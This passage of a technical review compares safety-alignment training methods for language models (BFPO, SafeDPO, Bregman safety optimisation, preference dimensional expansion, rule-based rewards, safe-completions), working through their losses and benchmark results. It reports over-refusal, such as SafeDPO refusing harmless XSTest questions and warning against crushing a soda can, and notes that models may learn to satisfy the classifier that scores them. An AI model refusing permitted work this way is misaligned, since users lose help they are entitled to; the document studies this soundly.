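BFPO, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, avoids reinforcement learning and both scoring models. Its training data must show which response in each pair is more helpful, regardless of harm, and label each response as safe or unsafe. SafeDPO, another direct method, uses the same kind of safety labels to reorder pairs.

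BFPO ranks responses in four groups, from best to worst: helpful and safe, less helpful but safe, harmful and not very helpful, and harmful but helpful. Helpfulness therefore raises the rank of a safe response and lowers the rank of a harmful one. In the paper's example, a detailed account of where to buy heroin ranks below a brief remark about how people take it.

For each pair, a formula turns the labels into a target for the gap in implicit reward:

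$$g=\tfrac32\,S(y_u)-\tfrac12\,S(y_v)-\alpha$$

Here $y_u$ is the more useful response and $y_v$ the less useful one, $S$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the team set to 0.5. The loss is the squared distance from the target:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{BFPO}}=\frac{1}{\tau^2}\big(\hat r_u-\hat r_v-g\big)^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward from DPO with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$.

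Suppose raters judge the factory manager's four responses on usefulness alone. They might rank them A, D, C, B, with D second because it gives workable instructions that would avoid most of the bill. The table shows the target for each kind of pair.

| More useful response | Less useful response | $g$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | +1 | A should lead D by 1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 | A should lead B by 0.5 |
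| Harmful | Harmful | −0.5 | C should lead D by 0.5 |
| Harmful | Safe | −1 | B should lead D by 1 |

The resulting order is A, B, C, D, which matches the careful rater's, even though ranking by usefulness alone would have put B last. At this setting, a safe response should lead a harmful one by 1 regardless of which is more useful, so B's position relative to C and D no longer depends on how useful raters think B is.

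Training on these targets treats the two kinds of rejected response differently. When B and D each lose to A, DPO initially pushes them down equally. BFPO's initial push is proportional to the target, so it pushes D down twice as hard as B. BFPO's push also weakens as the gap approaches its target and reverses if the gap exceeds it, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap for as long as training continues.

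The targets can't all be met at once. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 1, A leads C by 1.5, but the target for that pair is 1. The best compromise over all six pairs gives implicit rewards of 0.625 for A, 0.375 for B, −0.375 for C and −0.625 for D. The gap at the safety boundary is then 0.75, three times the gap between the two safe responses.

BFPO ranks D last because of how useful it is, not how much damage it could do. If D were only a garbled hint about dumping waste and C a polished letter with a false excuse for the inspector, BFPO would rank C last. A yes-or-no harm label can't correct this, because a penalty that increases with severity needs a graded label. The loss also still raises one harmful response relative to another, which was Zou and colleagues' objection to the full-ranking loss.

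### What the proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that their loss has the same solution as reinforcement learning with a particular combined reward. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, their general formula gives

$$\big(p_{\text{safe}}+E_s-1\big)\big(p_{\text{help}}+\tfrac12\big)$$

where $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that people judge the response safe, $E_s$ is the average of that probability over the model's responses to the prompt, and $p_{\text{help}}$ is the probability that the response beats another one on usefulness. For a clearly safe response the first bracket is $E_s$, so usefulness raises the reward. For a clearly harmful one it is $E_s-1$, which is negative unless every response is safe, so usefulness lowers it.

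One step of the proof holds only if the safety of the competing responses is unrelated to their usefulness. On dangerous prompts the two are often closely related, because the most useful answers tend to be the harmful ones. This is the problem BFPO is meant to address, and it makes the equivalence only approximate for the prompts that matter most.

The team also ran a small simulation with four abstract responses, two safe and two unsafe. BFPO recovered the intended order. DPO recovered the order of usefulness, as did IPO, an earlier method that uses a squared loss with the same target for every pair. This confirms that BFPO's formula works as designed, but it is little evidence against the other two methods, which received only the usefulness ranking.

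### How much the safety labels helped

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback, treating all of those responses as safe, and 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured helpfulness by the win rate on AlpacaEval 2. To measure safety, they gave the models prompts designed to draw out harmful text and used a classifier to count the harmless responses. They also tested whether the models could answer questions about bias, ethics and toxicity.

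| Training | Helpfulness win rate | Harmless responses | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99% | 62.94% | 59.05% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34% | 96.91% | 56.42% |
| DPO, both | 14.71% | 39.71% | 58.35% |
| IPO, both | 13.15% | 89.76% | 58.41% |
| Reinforcement learning with a public reward model | 10.83% | 64.88% | 58.54% |
| BFPO, both | 13.33% | 95.24% | 59.09% |

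Compared with DPO on the same mixture, BFPO raised the share of harmless responses by about 56 percentage points and lost little helpfulness. Most of that gain doesn't come from labelling the safety of each response, because IPO achieved 50 of the 56 points with only a record of which answer in each safety pair was safer.

The ablations are consistent with this. With $\alpha$ at zero and the two datasets mixed at random, BFPO produced 88.76 per cent harmless responses, slightly fewer than IPO, but its win rate of 15.59 per cent was higher than IPO's. Drawing equal numbers of examples from each dataset raised the harmless share to 92.87 per cent, and restoring $\alpha$ raised it to 95.24 per cent. In a version of the experiment that trained small added matrices instead of selected layers, BFPO's harmless share was less than one percentage point higher than IPO's.

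Changing $\alpha$ reveals the price of safety that BFPO still contains. The target gap between two safe responses is $1-\alpha$, so a larger value gives the model less reason to prefer A to B:

| $\alpha$ | Target gap, A over B | Helpfulness win rate | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 13.61% | 87.39% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.06% | 91.73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.33% | 95.24% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 9.01% | 96.28% |
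| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.21% | 96.66% |

Up to 0.5, safety improves with almost no loss of helpfulness. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 removes less than a third of the remaining harmful responses but nearly halves the win rate. None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it's unclear how much of the lost helpfulness is over-refusal.

In a second experiment, the team started with Zephyr-7B, a chat model that already had preference training. They collected two responses to each of 9,000 harmful prompts, used a classifier to label harm and another model to rank helpfulness, and kept about 1,500 examples. About ten minutes of BFPO on four A100 GPUs raised the share of harmless responses from 62.94 to 88.79 per cent, compared with 74.39 per cent for DPO on the same data. The win rate rose from 10.99 to 14.41 per cent. But the same classifier labelled the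 training responses and scored the final ones for harm, so part of the safety improvement may come from learning to avoid what that classifier flags.

### The claim about a tenth of the cost

According to the paper's abstract, BFPO reaches the safety of labour-intensive methods with under 10 per cent of the computing and human effort. The paper supports this by comparing data sizes: 30,000 examples for BFPO, 300,000 for Beaver and one million for Llama 2. BFPO's total is exactly a tenth of Beaver's, or a fifth if the 30,000 helpfulness pairs are also counted.

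Zhang and colleagues report that training BFPO took about 12 hours on four A100 GPUs, including supervised fine-tuning, but give no equivalent figures for the other two models. BFPO probably does take less computing time, since it needs one round of training and no reward model, but they didn't measure the difference.

BFPO needed no new human labels because it could use those already in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the same line of work as Safe RLHF. A developer with a new definition of harm would have to collect new labels or trust a classifier to supply them.

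The claim of equal safety is fair if it refers to the text the models produce. BFPO's responses were harmless 95.24 per cent of the time, compared with 91.23 for Beaver and 96.21 for Llama 2. BFPO's overall safety average is higher than Llama 2's only because of the questions about bias and ethics, which test what a model recognises more than how it behaves. BFPO also started from a newer model than either, so it is hard to attribute its lead in helpfulness to the method.

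### When separate judgements are not enough

In the preprint *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the conflict between safety and helpfulness. They use one model to label safety and another to grade helpfulness from 1 to 5. They pair the highest-scoring safe response with the lowest-scoring unsafe one and train on these pairs with DPO, but the conflict persists.

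The starting Llama-3 model gave harmless responses 47 per cent of the time, and its helpfulness win rate was 50 per cent by definition. Training on helpfulness data alone raised the win rate to 68 per cent. Training on safety after helpfulness, using the separately judged pairs, raised harmlessness above 97 per cent but lowered the win rate to between 34 and 46 per cent. Training on both at once gave over 99 per cent harmless responses and a win rate of about 54 per cent. Sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 made little difference to this second result.

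Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the prompts. If someone asks only for something dangerous, there may be no answer that is both safe and very useful, and more than 30 per cent of the model's responses to such prompts received the lowest helpfulness grade. Training on these pairs can teach the model to give short, uninformative refusals, and it may start to answer ordinary questions the same way. Their tests are consistent with this because they measure safety and helpfulness on different sets of prompts, so a model could do well on both by refusing the dangerous requests and answering the ordinary ones fully.

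The remedy, called preference dimensional expansion, rewrites the prompts. A language model merges a dangerous request with a complementary one, so that a good answer can be useful while avoiding the harm. The factory manager's question already allows this, because A can be both safe and useful. The method keeps a rewritten prompt only if some of the model's responses pass the safety check and others fail, then chooses the version with the largest gap in the score it is meant to improve.

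When about 5,900 rewritten examples replaced the pure safety data, a model trained on both goals at once gave 96.54 per cent harmless responses and had a win rate of 79.13 per cent. This run used different helpfulness data from the one that had a win rate of 54 per cent, so the two win rates aren't directly comparable. Two earlier methods trained on the same newer mixture gave 94 to 95 per cent harmless responses, with win rates of 69 to 70 per cent. The supposed ceiling therefore depends on the data and the method as well as on how many purposes a prompt contains.

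These findings qualify the case for separate labels more than they count against it. The method relies on separate labels, because a single ranking couldn't identify the most useful response among the safe ones. But Huang and colleagues didn't train on the rewritten prompts with a single overall ranking, so their results don't show how much the separate labels contribute.

Their way of choosing the losing response can also leave harmful instructions out of the loss. When the goal is helpfulness, they reject the least useful of the unsafe responses. In the factory manager example, they would reject C, and the loss would never include D, the workable instructions for dumping waste.

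## SafeDPO and Bregman safety optimisation: reordering pairs and adding a safety margin

SafeDPO (Kim, Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses safety labels to correct the order of the training pairs, then trains on them almost exactly as DPO does. It needs only a record of which response in each pair is more helpful and a yes-or-no label for whether each one is harmful. It also adds a safety margin, an extra gap that the loss requires when a safe response is preferred to a harmful one. In their May 2026 paper on Bregman safety optimisation (BSO), Nguyen and colleagues derive that margin from a fixed penalty on harmful responses, then build stronger losses from the same derivation. Both methods push harmful responses down harder than responses that are only less helpful, but the experiments suggest that reordering the pairs matters more than the margin.

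### Swapping, dropping and adding a margin

SafeDPO starts with pairs ranked by helpfulness alone and changes them in three ways:

- It swaps a pair if the winner is harmful and the loser is safe.
- It drops a pair if both responses are harmful.
- It adds a safety margin if only the loser is harmful, which includes every swapped pair.

For each remaining pair, the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-(h_l-h_w)\,\Delta\big)$$

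where $w$ and $l$ are the winner and loser after any swap, $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, and $\Delta$ is the size of the margin. When both responses are safe, the extra term is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. The margin works like the offset that Amini and colleagues proposed, except that it depends on a safety label instead of the strength of the raters' preference.

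Suppose raters rank the factory manager's four responses by usefulness alone as A, D, C, B. SafeDPO treats the six pairs as follows:

| Original pair | Operation | Pair used in training | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | None | A over B | No |
| A over C | None | A over C | Yes |
| A over D | None | A over D | Yes |
| D over B | Swap | B over D | Yes |
| C over B | Swap | B over C | Yes |
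| D over C | Drop | None | None |

The average derivatives at equal implicit rewards show how much this changes. As before, training pushes a response down when the number is positive.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| SafeDPO, no margin | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| SafeDPO, margin of 10 | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

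DPO pushes down the harmless response B hardest and pushes up D, the instructions for releasing toxic waste. SafeDPO reverses both, and it also avoids Zou and colleagues' objection to full-ranking losses, because a harmful response is never the preferred one in a pair.

*SafeDPO* by Kim, Jang and colleagues added the rule for dropping pairs after its May 2025 preprint, which kept pairs of harmful responses in the training data in their original order. In that version, D would have ranked above C because raters found it more useful. With a margin of 10, D's average derivative would have been +0.25, against +0.42 for C, so the more dangerous answer would have received the weaker push. But the preprint and the published paper report nearly the same safety results, so it's unclear how much the change matters in practice.

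Dropping pairs also removes a dangerous prompt from training if every response collected for it is harmful, even though the model may badly need correcting on that prompt.

### Where the swap comes from

Safe RLHF started from a strict rule against harmful responses but relaxed it to a limit on average cost. Kim and colleagues return to the strict rule by giving every harmful response a reward of minus infinity. This makes the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in DPO's formula for the ideal model zero for harmful responses, so the ideal model never produces them.

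With these rewards, a safe response beats a harmful one with certainty under Bradley–Terry, no matter how useful the harmful one is. A record in which D beats B contradicts the rewards, and swapping the two responses gives the order they imply. When both responses are harmful, the gap between their rewards is undefined. Kim and colleagues drop these pairs because the ideal model would give both responses zero probability.

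The proof behind SafeDPO's guarantee of zero harmful output assumes that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. This assumption is mild, since a refusal usually counts as safe. The larger limitation is that the guarantee applies only to an ideal model that training can't reach. A language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, and training stops after a finite number of updates.

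Kim and colleagues also prove that the margin leaves the ideal model unchanged. Once a safe response is always preferred to a harmful one, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, with or without a margin. In practice, the margin can still change the trained model, because it affects how large the gap is when training stops.

### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on the release of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 training pairs, using a margin of 10 and a $\beta$ of 0.1. They compared SafeDPO with Safe RLHF, several versions of DPO and SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness first and safety second. They used public scoring models to rate the answers for helpfulness and harm, and scaled helpfulness so that the starting model scored 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness scored 10.

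Over-refusal comes from a separate test, XSTest, which contains 250 harmless questions, many of them with alarming wording, and 200 dangerous ones.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmless, by scoring model | Harmless, by GPT-4 | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.00 | 45.49% | 53.01% | Not reported |
| DPO, ranked by helpfulness | 10.00 | 37.59% | 43.36% | 0% |
| DPO, ranked by harmlessness | 0.52 | 75.69% | 83.83% | 4.0% |
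| DPO, safe winners only | 9.08 | 49.75% | 58.65% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 88.97% | 96.62% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.60% | 96.12% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.87% | 100% | 12.4% |

By these measures SafeDPO is the safest method, and it is about as helpful as Safe RLHF. It also trains much faster, taking about 23 minutes on a machine with 16 A100 GPUs, while Safe RLHF took nearly ten hours, including the training of its reward and cost models. Across models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 95.5 and 97.9 per cent of SafeDPO's responses were harmless.

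The perfect score that GPT-4 gave should be read with some caution. Both judges rated the same answers to about 800 prompts, and the scoring model flagged 25 as harmful while GPT-4 flagged none, so they apply different standards for what counts as harmful.

Human raters also found a smaller difference between the methods. Five annotators judged two answers from each model to 100 test questions. They rated 94.3 per cent of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9 per cent helpful, compared with 93.2 and 49.7 per cent for Safe RLHF. These gaps are too small to show that SafeDPO is better. The annotators rated only 43 per cent of the starting model's answers safe but 86.8 per cent helpful, because their instructions were to ignore safety when judging helpfulness.

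GPT-4 gave SafeDPO the highest helpfulness score of any method, but Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 often marked harmful answers as unhelpful even when they were informative. To remove this effect, they compared SafeDPO with Safe RLHF only in cases where both had given a safe answer. GPT-5.1 then preferred SafeDPO's answer about 60 per cent of the time. SafeDPO's safe answers may therefore be somewhat more helpful, though the human ratings show no such advantage overall.

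SafeDPO's clearest drawback is over-refusal. It fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 harmless XSTest questions, compared with eight for Safe RLHF. When asked how to crush an empty soda can, the model warned that crushing it might be dangerous and suggested recycling it instead. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) also found more over-refusal under SafeDPO. On XSTest's 200 dangerous questions, however, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers, while Safe RLHF gave them to 15.5 per cent.

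Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict rule, which allows no response that might be harmful. That is plausible, but they report XSTest results for SafeDPO only with a margin of 10. A run without the margin would show whether the refusals come from the reordered pairs or from the margin.

### Most of the safety gain comes from swapped pairs

Kim and colleagues tested the margin separately by adding it to the three versions of DPO. The figures for each method differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

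| Training pairs | Harmless, no margin | Harmless, margin of 10 | Helpfulness, no margin | Helpfulness, margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by helpfulness | 38.6% | 51.6% | 10.00 | 9.18 |
| Safe winners only | 50.5% | 62.1% | 9.04 | 8.82 |
| Ranked by harmlessness | 76.8% | 93.9% | 1.04 | 3.43 |

In the same series, SafeDPO with a margin of 10 gave harmless answers 97.2 per cent of the time and scored 4.86 for helpfulness. The most informative comparison is with DPO on safe winners only. With the margin added, that method uses the same loss and pairs as SafeDPO, but drops the pairs that SafeDPO swaps. Restoring those pairs in the corrected order raises the share of harmless answers from 62 to 97 per cent and lowers helpfulness from 8.82 to 4.86.

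This makes sense, because a swapped pair is one in which the harmful answer was more useful than the safe one. Removing these pairs avoids rewarding the harmful answer but teaches the model little about refusing. Swapping them trains the model directly against the harmful answer. Swapping probably also causes much of the lost helpfulness, because the model learns to choose answers that people found less useful.

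The margin can still make a large difference. When DPO used the harmlessness ranking, adding the margin raised the share of harmless responses by 17 percentage points and also improved helpfulness. For SafeDPO, Kim and colleagues found that safety was close to Safe RLHF's even without a margin and stayed high for margins from 2 to 20. A margin of 50 damaged helpfulness.

### Deriving the margin from a penalty

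Kim and colleagues justify the margin by intuition. A wider gap between safe and harmful responses should make the harmful ones rarer. Nguyen and colleagues instead derive it from a change to the reward. They subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of every harmful response:

$$r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\kappa\,h(y)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for helpfulness and $\kappa$ is the penalty, which the paper calls $C$ (a letter already taken by response C). Putting the new reward into the formula for the ideal model gives the odds between any two responses:

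$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\cdot\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\cdot e^{-\kappa(h_w-h_l)/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a rater finds $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$. The ideal odds are therefore the reference model's odds, multiplied by one factor for helpfulness and another for safety.

Suppose B and D have helpfulness rewards of 0 and 2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, helpfulness alone multiplies the odds of B over D by $e^{-20}$. A penalty of 10 on D multiplies them by $e^{100}$, for a combined factor of $e^{80}$ in favour of B. A penalty below 2 would not overcome D's advantage in helpfulness.

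Taking logarithms, multiplying by $\beta$ and moving the reference model's odds to the other side gives the relation in terms of implicit rewards:

$$\hat r_w-\hat r_l=(r_w-r_l)-\kappa(h_w-h_l)$$

Bradley–Terry needs the helpfulness gap $r_w-r_l$, since the raters judged helpfulness. Solving for that gap and putting it into the usual loss gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l+\kappa(h_w-h_l)\big)$$

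If the winner is safe and the loser is harmful, $h_w-h_l=-1$ and the penalty becomes a margin of $\kappa$. The loss is then the same as SafeDPO's with $\Delta=\kappa$.

The formula matches exactly, but the data do not. The derivation uses the raters' original ranking, in which harmful responses can still win. When D beats B, the penalty has the opposite sign, so the loss treats the pair as almost completely learned. With a penalty of 10, the pair starts with a weight of only 0.00005. D's win therefore has almost no effect on training, but the pair doesn't push D down either. That depends on other records in which raters chose the safe answer in a similar comparison, and these may be rare when the harmful answer is clearly more useful.

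Kim and colleagues effectively tested this version when they added a margin of 10 to DPO on the helpfulness ranking. Only 51.6 per cent of the answers were harmless, far short of the ideal implied by the derivation.

Nguyen and colleagues also swap and drop pairs, and they present these steps as a substitute for a very large penalty on harmful responses. A large enough penalty would rank every safe response above every harmful one. It would also make the order of two harmful responses irrelevant, because the ideal model would almost never produce either. But using such a large penalty directly in the loss makes training unstable. Swapping pairs ranks the safe responses first without it, and a moderate penalty can then serve as the margin.

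In the derivation, the penalty sets how useful a harmful response must be to make up for its harm. After swapping, the safe response wins every comparison with a harmful one, so the ideal gap between them is infinite whatever the penalty. The penalty then controls only how strongly and for how long training pushes the two responses apart.

### How the margin changes the push

For a safe winner and a harmful loser, the weight in the gradient of SafeDPO's loss is

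$$\sigma\big(\Delta-(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big)$$

With no margin and equal implicit rewards, this is 0.5. A margin of 2 raises it to 0.88 and a margin of 5 to 0.99, but it can never exceed 1. The margin can therefore at most double the initial push. Its main effect comes later, as the gap between the two responses grows:

| Gap in implicit reward | Weight, no margin | Weight, margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|
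| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.000006 | 0.12 |

Without a margin, the pair has almost no effect on training once the gap reaches 5. With a margin of 10, its effect at that gap is still near full strength. With this margin and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the effect falls to half only when the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of $e^{100}$ from their starting value.

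The push lasts longer against a harmful rejected response than against a harmless one. When A is preferred to the harmful D, the safety margin keeps the push going long after the model has learned the order, whereas it fades quickly when A is preferred to the harmless B, because that pair has no margin.

A margin can be too large. A margin of 50 keeps the weight of pairs of safe and harmful responses close to 1 until the odds have changed by a factor approaching $e^{500}$, which is nearly the constant weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found harmful. Kim and colleagues say this is why the model became less helpful at that setting, and they suggest margins between 0 and 10.

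### BSO's losses without a ceiling

Nguyen and colleagues regard the ceiling of 1 as a weakness, because a loss concerned with safety should be able to give pairs of safe and harmful responses much more weight. Their alternative begins with a ratio for each pair:

$$R=e^{-\left(\hat r_w-\hat r_l+\kappa(h_w-h_l)\right)}$$

$R$ is the model's odds that a rater would find the loser more helpful. The true odds are $(1-p)/p$. If the two agree for every pair, the model has reached the ideal odds in the derivation, so training can aim to match $R$ to $(1-p)/p$.

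BSO measures the mismatch between the true odds and $R$ with a Bregman divergence. Each Bregman divergence comes from a convex function $h(\cdot)$, a curve that bends upwards everywhere. The divergence is the height of the curve at the true odds above the straight line that touches the curve at $R$. It is zero only when the true odds and $R$ are equal, so every choice of $h$ leads to the same ideal model if the model is flexible enough. Different choices penalise errors differently during training.

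One curve gives the loss $\log(1+R)$, which is SafeDPO's logistic loss in another form. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a curve called the scaled Basu's power divergence. Leaving out a constant, its loss for one pair is

$$\ell_\lambda=\frac14\left(\frac{R^{1+\lambda}}{1+\lambda}-\frac{R^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}\right)$$

and the pair's weight in the gradient is

$$W_\lambda=\frac{R^{1+\lambda}+R^{-\lambda}}{4}$$

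The number $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight grows. Dividing by 4 gives a pair with no margin the same starting weight as in DPO. For a safe winner and a harmful loser, $R$ starts at $e^{\kappa}$, so the weight now rises with the penalty and has no upper limit:

| Penalty | Starting weight, logistic loss | Starting weight, BSO with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.9 |
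| 5 | 0.99 | 101 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

The last row uses the penalty that worked best in the experiments. Taken literally, the formula gives a pair such as B over D a starting weight about 2 × 10¹⁵ times that of A over B. The team capped the overall size of each update, but such a cap shrinks every pair's contribution by the same factor. Unless the training code also limits the weight of individual pairs, early in training comparisons between two safe responses would have almost no influence on any batch that also contains a harmful loser. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the loss keeps pairs with a harmful loser influential without disturbing ordinary ones.

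Nguyen and colleagues examine the weight when $R$ is near 1 and when it is very large, but not when it is very small, which happens once the model has separated a pair. The term $R^{-\lambda}$ then grows. For two safe responses with $\lambda$ at 0.2, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.38 as the gap widens, then rises to 0.68 at a gap of 5 and 1.85 at a gap of 10. DPO's weight is close to zero at both gaps.

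In theory, records with the opposite label would stop this growth, because the loss heavily penalises large errors on them. Swapping removes all such records from comparisons between safe and harmful responses, and most individual pairs have only one label anyway. The loss can then keep pushing responses apart with increasing force. The problem is much worse at a $\lambda$ of 1, where the weight is 37 at a gap of 5 and about 5,500 at a gap of 10.

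### How strong the penalty can be

Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on two small instruction-following models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the same training pairs as Kim and colleagues. They report that BSO was both safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on each model, and that the improvement was larger on Qwen. They present these results only in charts, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

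They then varied the penalty on the Qwen model from 5 to 50, with $\lambda$ at 0.2:

- Small penalties preserved helpfulness but improved safety only slightly.
- The best balance came at a penalty of 30, where BSO was slightly safer than SafeDPO.
- At 40 and above, performance declined. The model became more cautious without becoming safer.

With the penalty fixed at 30, the best $\lambda$ was 0.2. Results were slightly worse at 0.3 and 0.5, and both safety and helpfulness collapsed at 0.6 and especially at 1. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that too much weight on harmful rejected responses overwhelms the helpfulness signal. The rising weight on pairs that the model has already separated may also contribute to the collapse, since it grows with $\lambda$.

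These results differ from SafeDPO's, where even a margin of zero gave good safety and anything up to 20 worked, but the margins aren't on a common scale. Raising the margin from 5 to 20 hardly changes the starting weight in the logistic loss, but multiplies it by about 65 million in BSO with $\lambda$ at 0.2. The experiments also used different models. In both sets of experiments, more pressure against harmful responses eventually stops helping, and the safe range depends on the loss.

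BSO's advantage over SafeDPO also depends on tuning, because BSO has two settings that interact and the advantage exists only in a narrow range of $\lambda$. If the team chose these settings using the same prompts as the final comparison, the results would favour BSO. Replications on other models, with SafeDPO tuned equally carefully, would make the comparison more convincing.

### The scoring models

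The main results in both papers depend on scoring models from PKU-Alignment, the group that also released the training dataset. The training labels and the scores therefore probably reflect a similar idea of harm. A model could score well by learning that group's judgements, including any mistakes in them.

Kim and colleagues show that the choice of scoring models can change which method comes out ahead. With an older pair, closely related to the models that Safe RLHF trains against, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO only 1.35. With a newer pair, SafeDPO scored slightly higher. They conclude that Safe RLHF had overfitted to its own scoring models. SafeDPO is less exposed to this problem because it never trains against a scoring model, but the reversal makes small differences in these scores hard to trust.

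Nguyen and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V4, an unrelated language model, to judge the answers from Llama-3.2-3B. BSO again came first for both safety and helpfulness, which is independent support for the earlier result. They did not run a test of over-refusal such as XSTest, which is a significant gap because SafeDPO did worst on that measure and BSO can apply a much stronger push.

### One penalty for every harmful response

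SafeDPO and BSO both reduce harm to a yes-or-no label. C and D are both labelled 1, although D is far more dangerous, so the same margin applies when either is rejected in favour of A or B, and training initially pushes both down equally hard.

Subtracting the same penalty from C and D also preserves any difference in their helpfulness. If D has a helpfulness reward of 2 and C has 1, a penalty of 10 reduces these to −8 and −9. The ideal model would rarely produce either, but the ratio of D's probability to C's would still be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times what it is in the reference model. Dropping the pair avoids training the model directly on this preference, but the loss doesn't train it to prefer C either.

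The label also penalises an answer that annotators only just judged harmful as heavily as D. If the annotators were wrong, training pushes hard against a reasonable answer, which could add to over-refusal, though neither paper tests this.

Both teams recognise the limitation. The preprint of *SafeDPO* lists continuous measures of safety as future work, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to graded judgements of harm. The penalty formula would need little change to handle severity levels. If annotators gave C a severity of 1 and D a severity of 3, a penalty of 10 per level would leave rewards of −9 and −28. D would rank well below C despite being more useful, and training could use the pair instead of dropping it.

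## Penalties that grow with severity: OpenAI's safe-completions

SafeDPO and BSO apply the same penalty to an excuse for delaying an inspection (C) and to instructions that could poison a town (D). OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, reduces a response's reward more for more serious violations of safety rules, at least up to a point.

Safe-completion training is reinforcement learning on outputs that other models score, not training on ranked pairs. Unlike a ranking, scores can record where the safety boundary lies and how far a response has crossed it. OpenAI's tests suggest that the remaining failures are milder after this training. The tests don't show that grading by severity is the reason, because OpenAI changed several parts of its safety training at once.

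### Rule-based rewards came first

OpenAI had already tried scoring responses against written rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method that the company developed for GPT-4. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it apologises, refuses, criticises the user or supplies what the user asked for. The reward is then a sum:

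$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model for helpfulness alone, each $\phi_i$ is a feature such as the probability that the response contains an apology, and $w_i$ is its weight. Mu and colleagues fit the weights so that the total reward ranks example responses as the rules require.

They give a simplified rule for requests that the model should refuse. A short apology and refusal scores 7, losing a point for each fault, such as a judgemental tone, and any response with prohibited content scores 1. This scale distinguishes finely between refusals but would give both C and D a 1. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety feedback and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone.

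The rules also depended on first deciding whether to refuse the prompt, refuse it gently or comply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* argues that such decisions are brittle when the user's purpose is unclear. In its main example, someone asks for the current, battery and wiring needed to light a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with refusal-based safety training, answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when different wording made the same request sound suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the wording was neutral, but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

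### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

Safe-completion training begins with supervised examples. A reasoning model reads the safety policy for the type of request and chooses between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI filters out the unsafe examples and trains on the rest without the policy in the prompt, so the model learns to apply it from memory.

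In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for response $i$ is

$$r_i=h_i\,s_i$$

where $h_i$ is helpfulness and $s_i$ is safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. (In SafeDPO's loss, $h$ was the label for harm.) The two scores work as follows:

- Safety is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Values in between are for borderline violations of low severity.
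- Helpfulness is high if the response does what the user asked. It can also be high if the response helps indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering relevant alternatives.

The table shows assumed scores for the factory manager's four responses. The paper doesn't name its reinforcement learning algorithm, but a common approach compares each reward with the average for the same prompt, then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The last column shows the difference between each reward and the average.

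| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe and useful) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.53 |
| B (safe but vague) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.03 |
| C (mildly harmful) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.19 |
| D (seriously harmful) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.37 |

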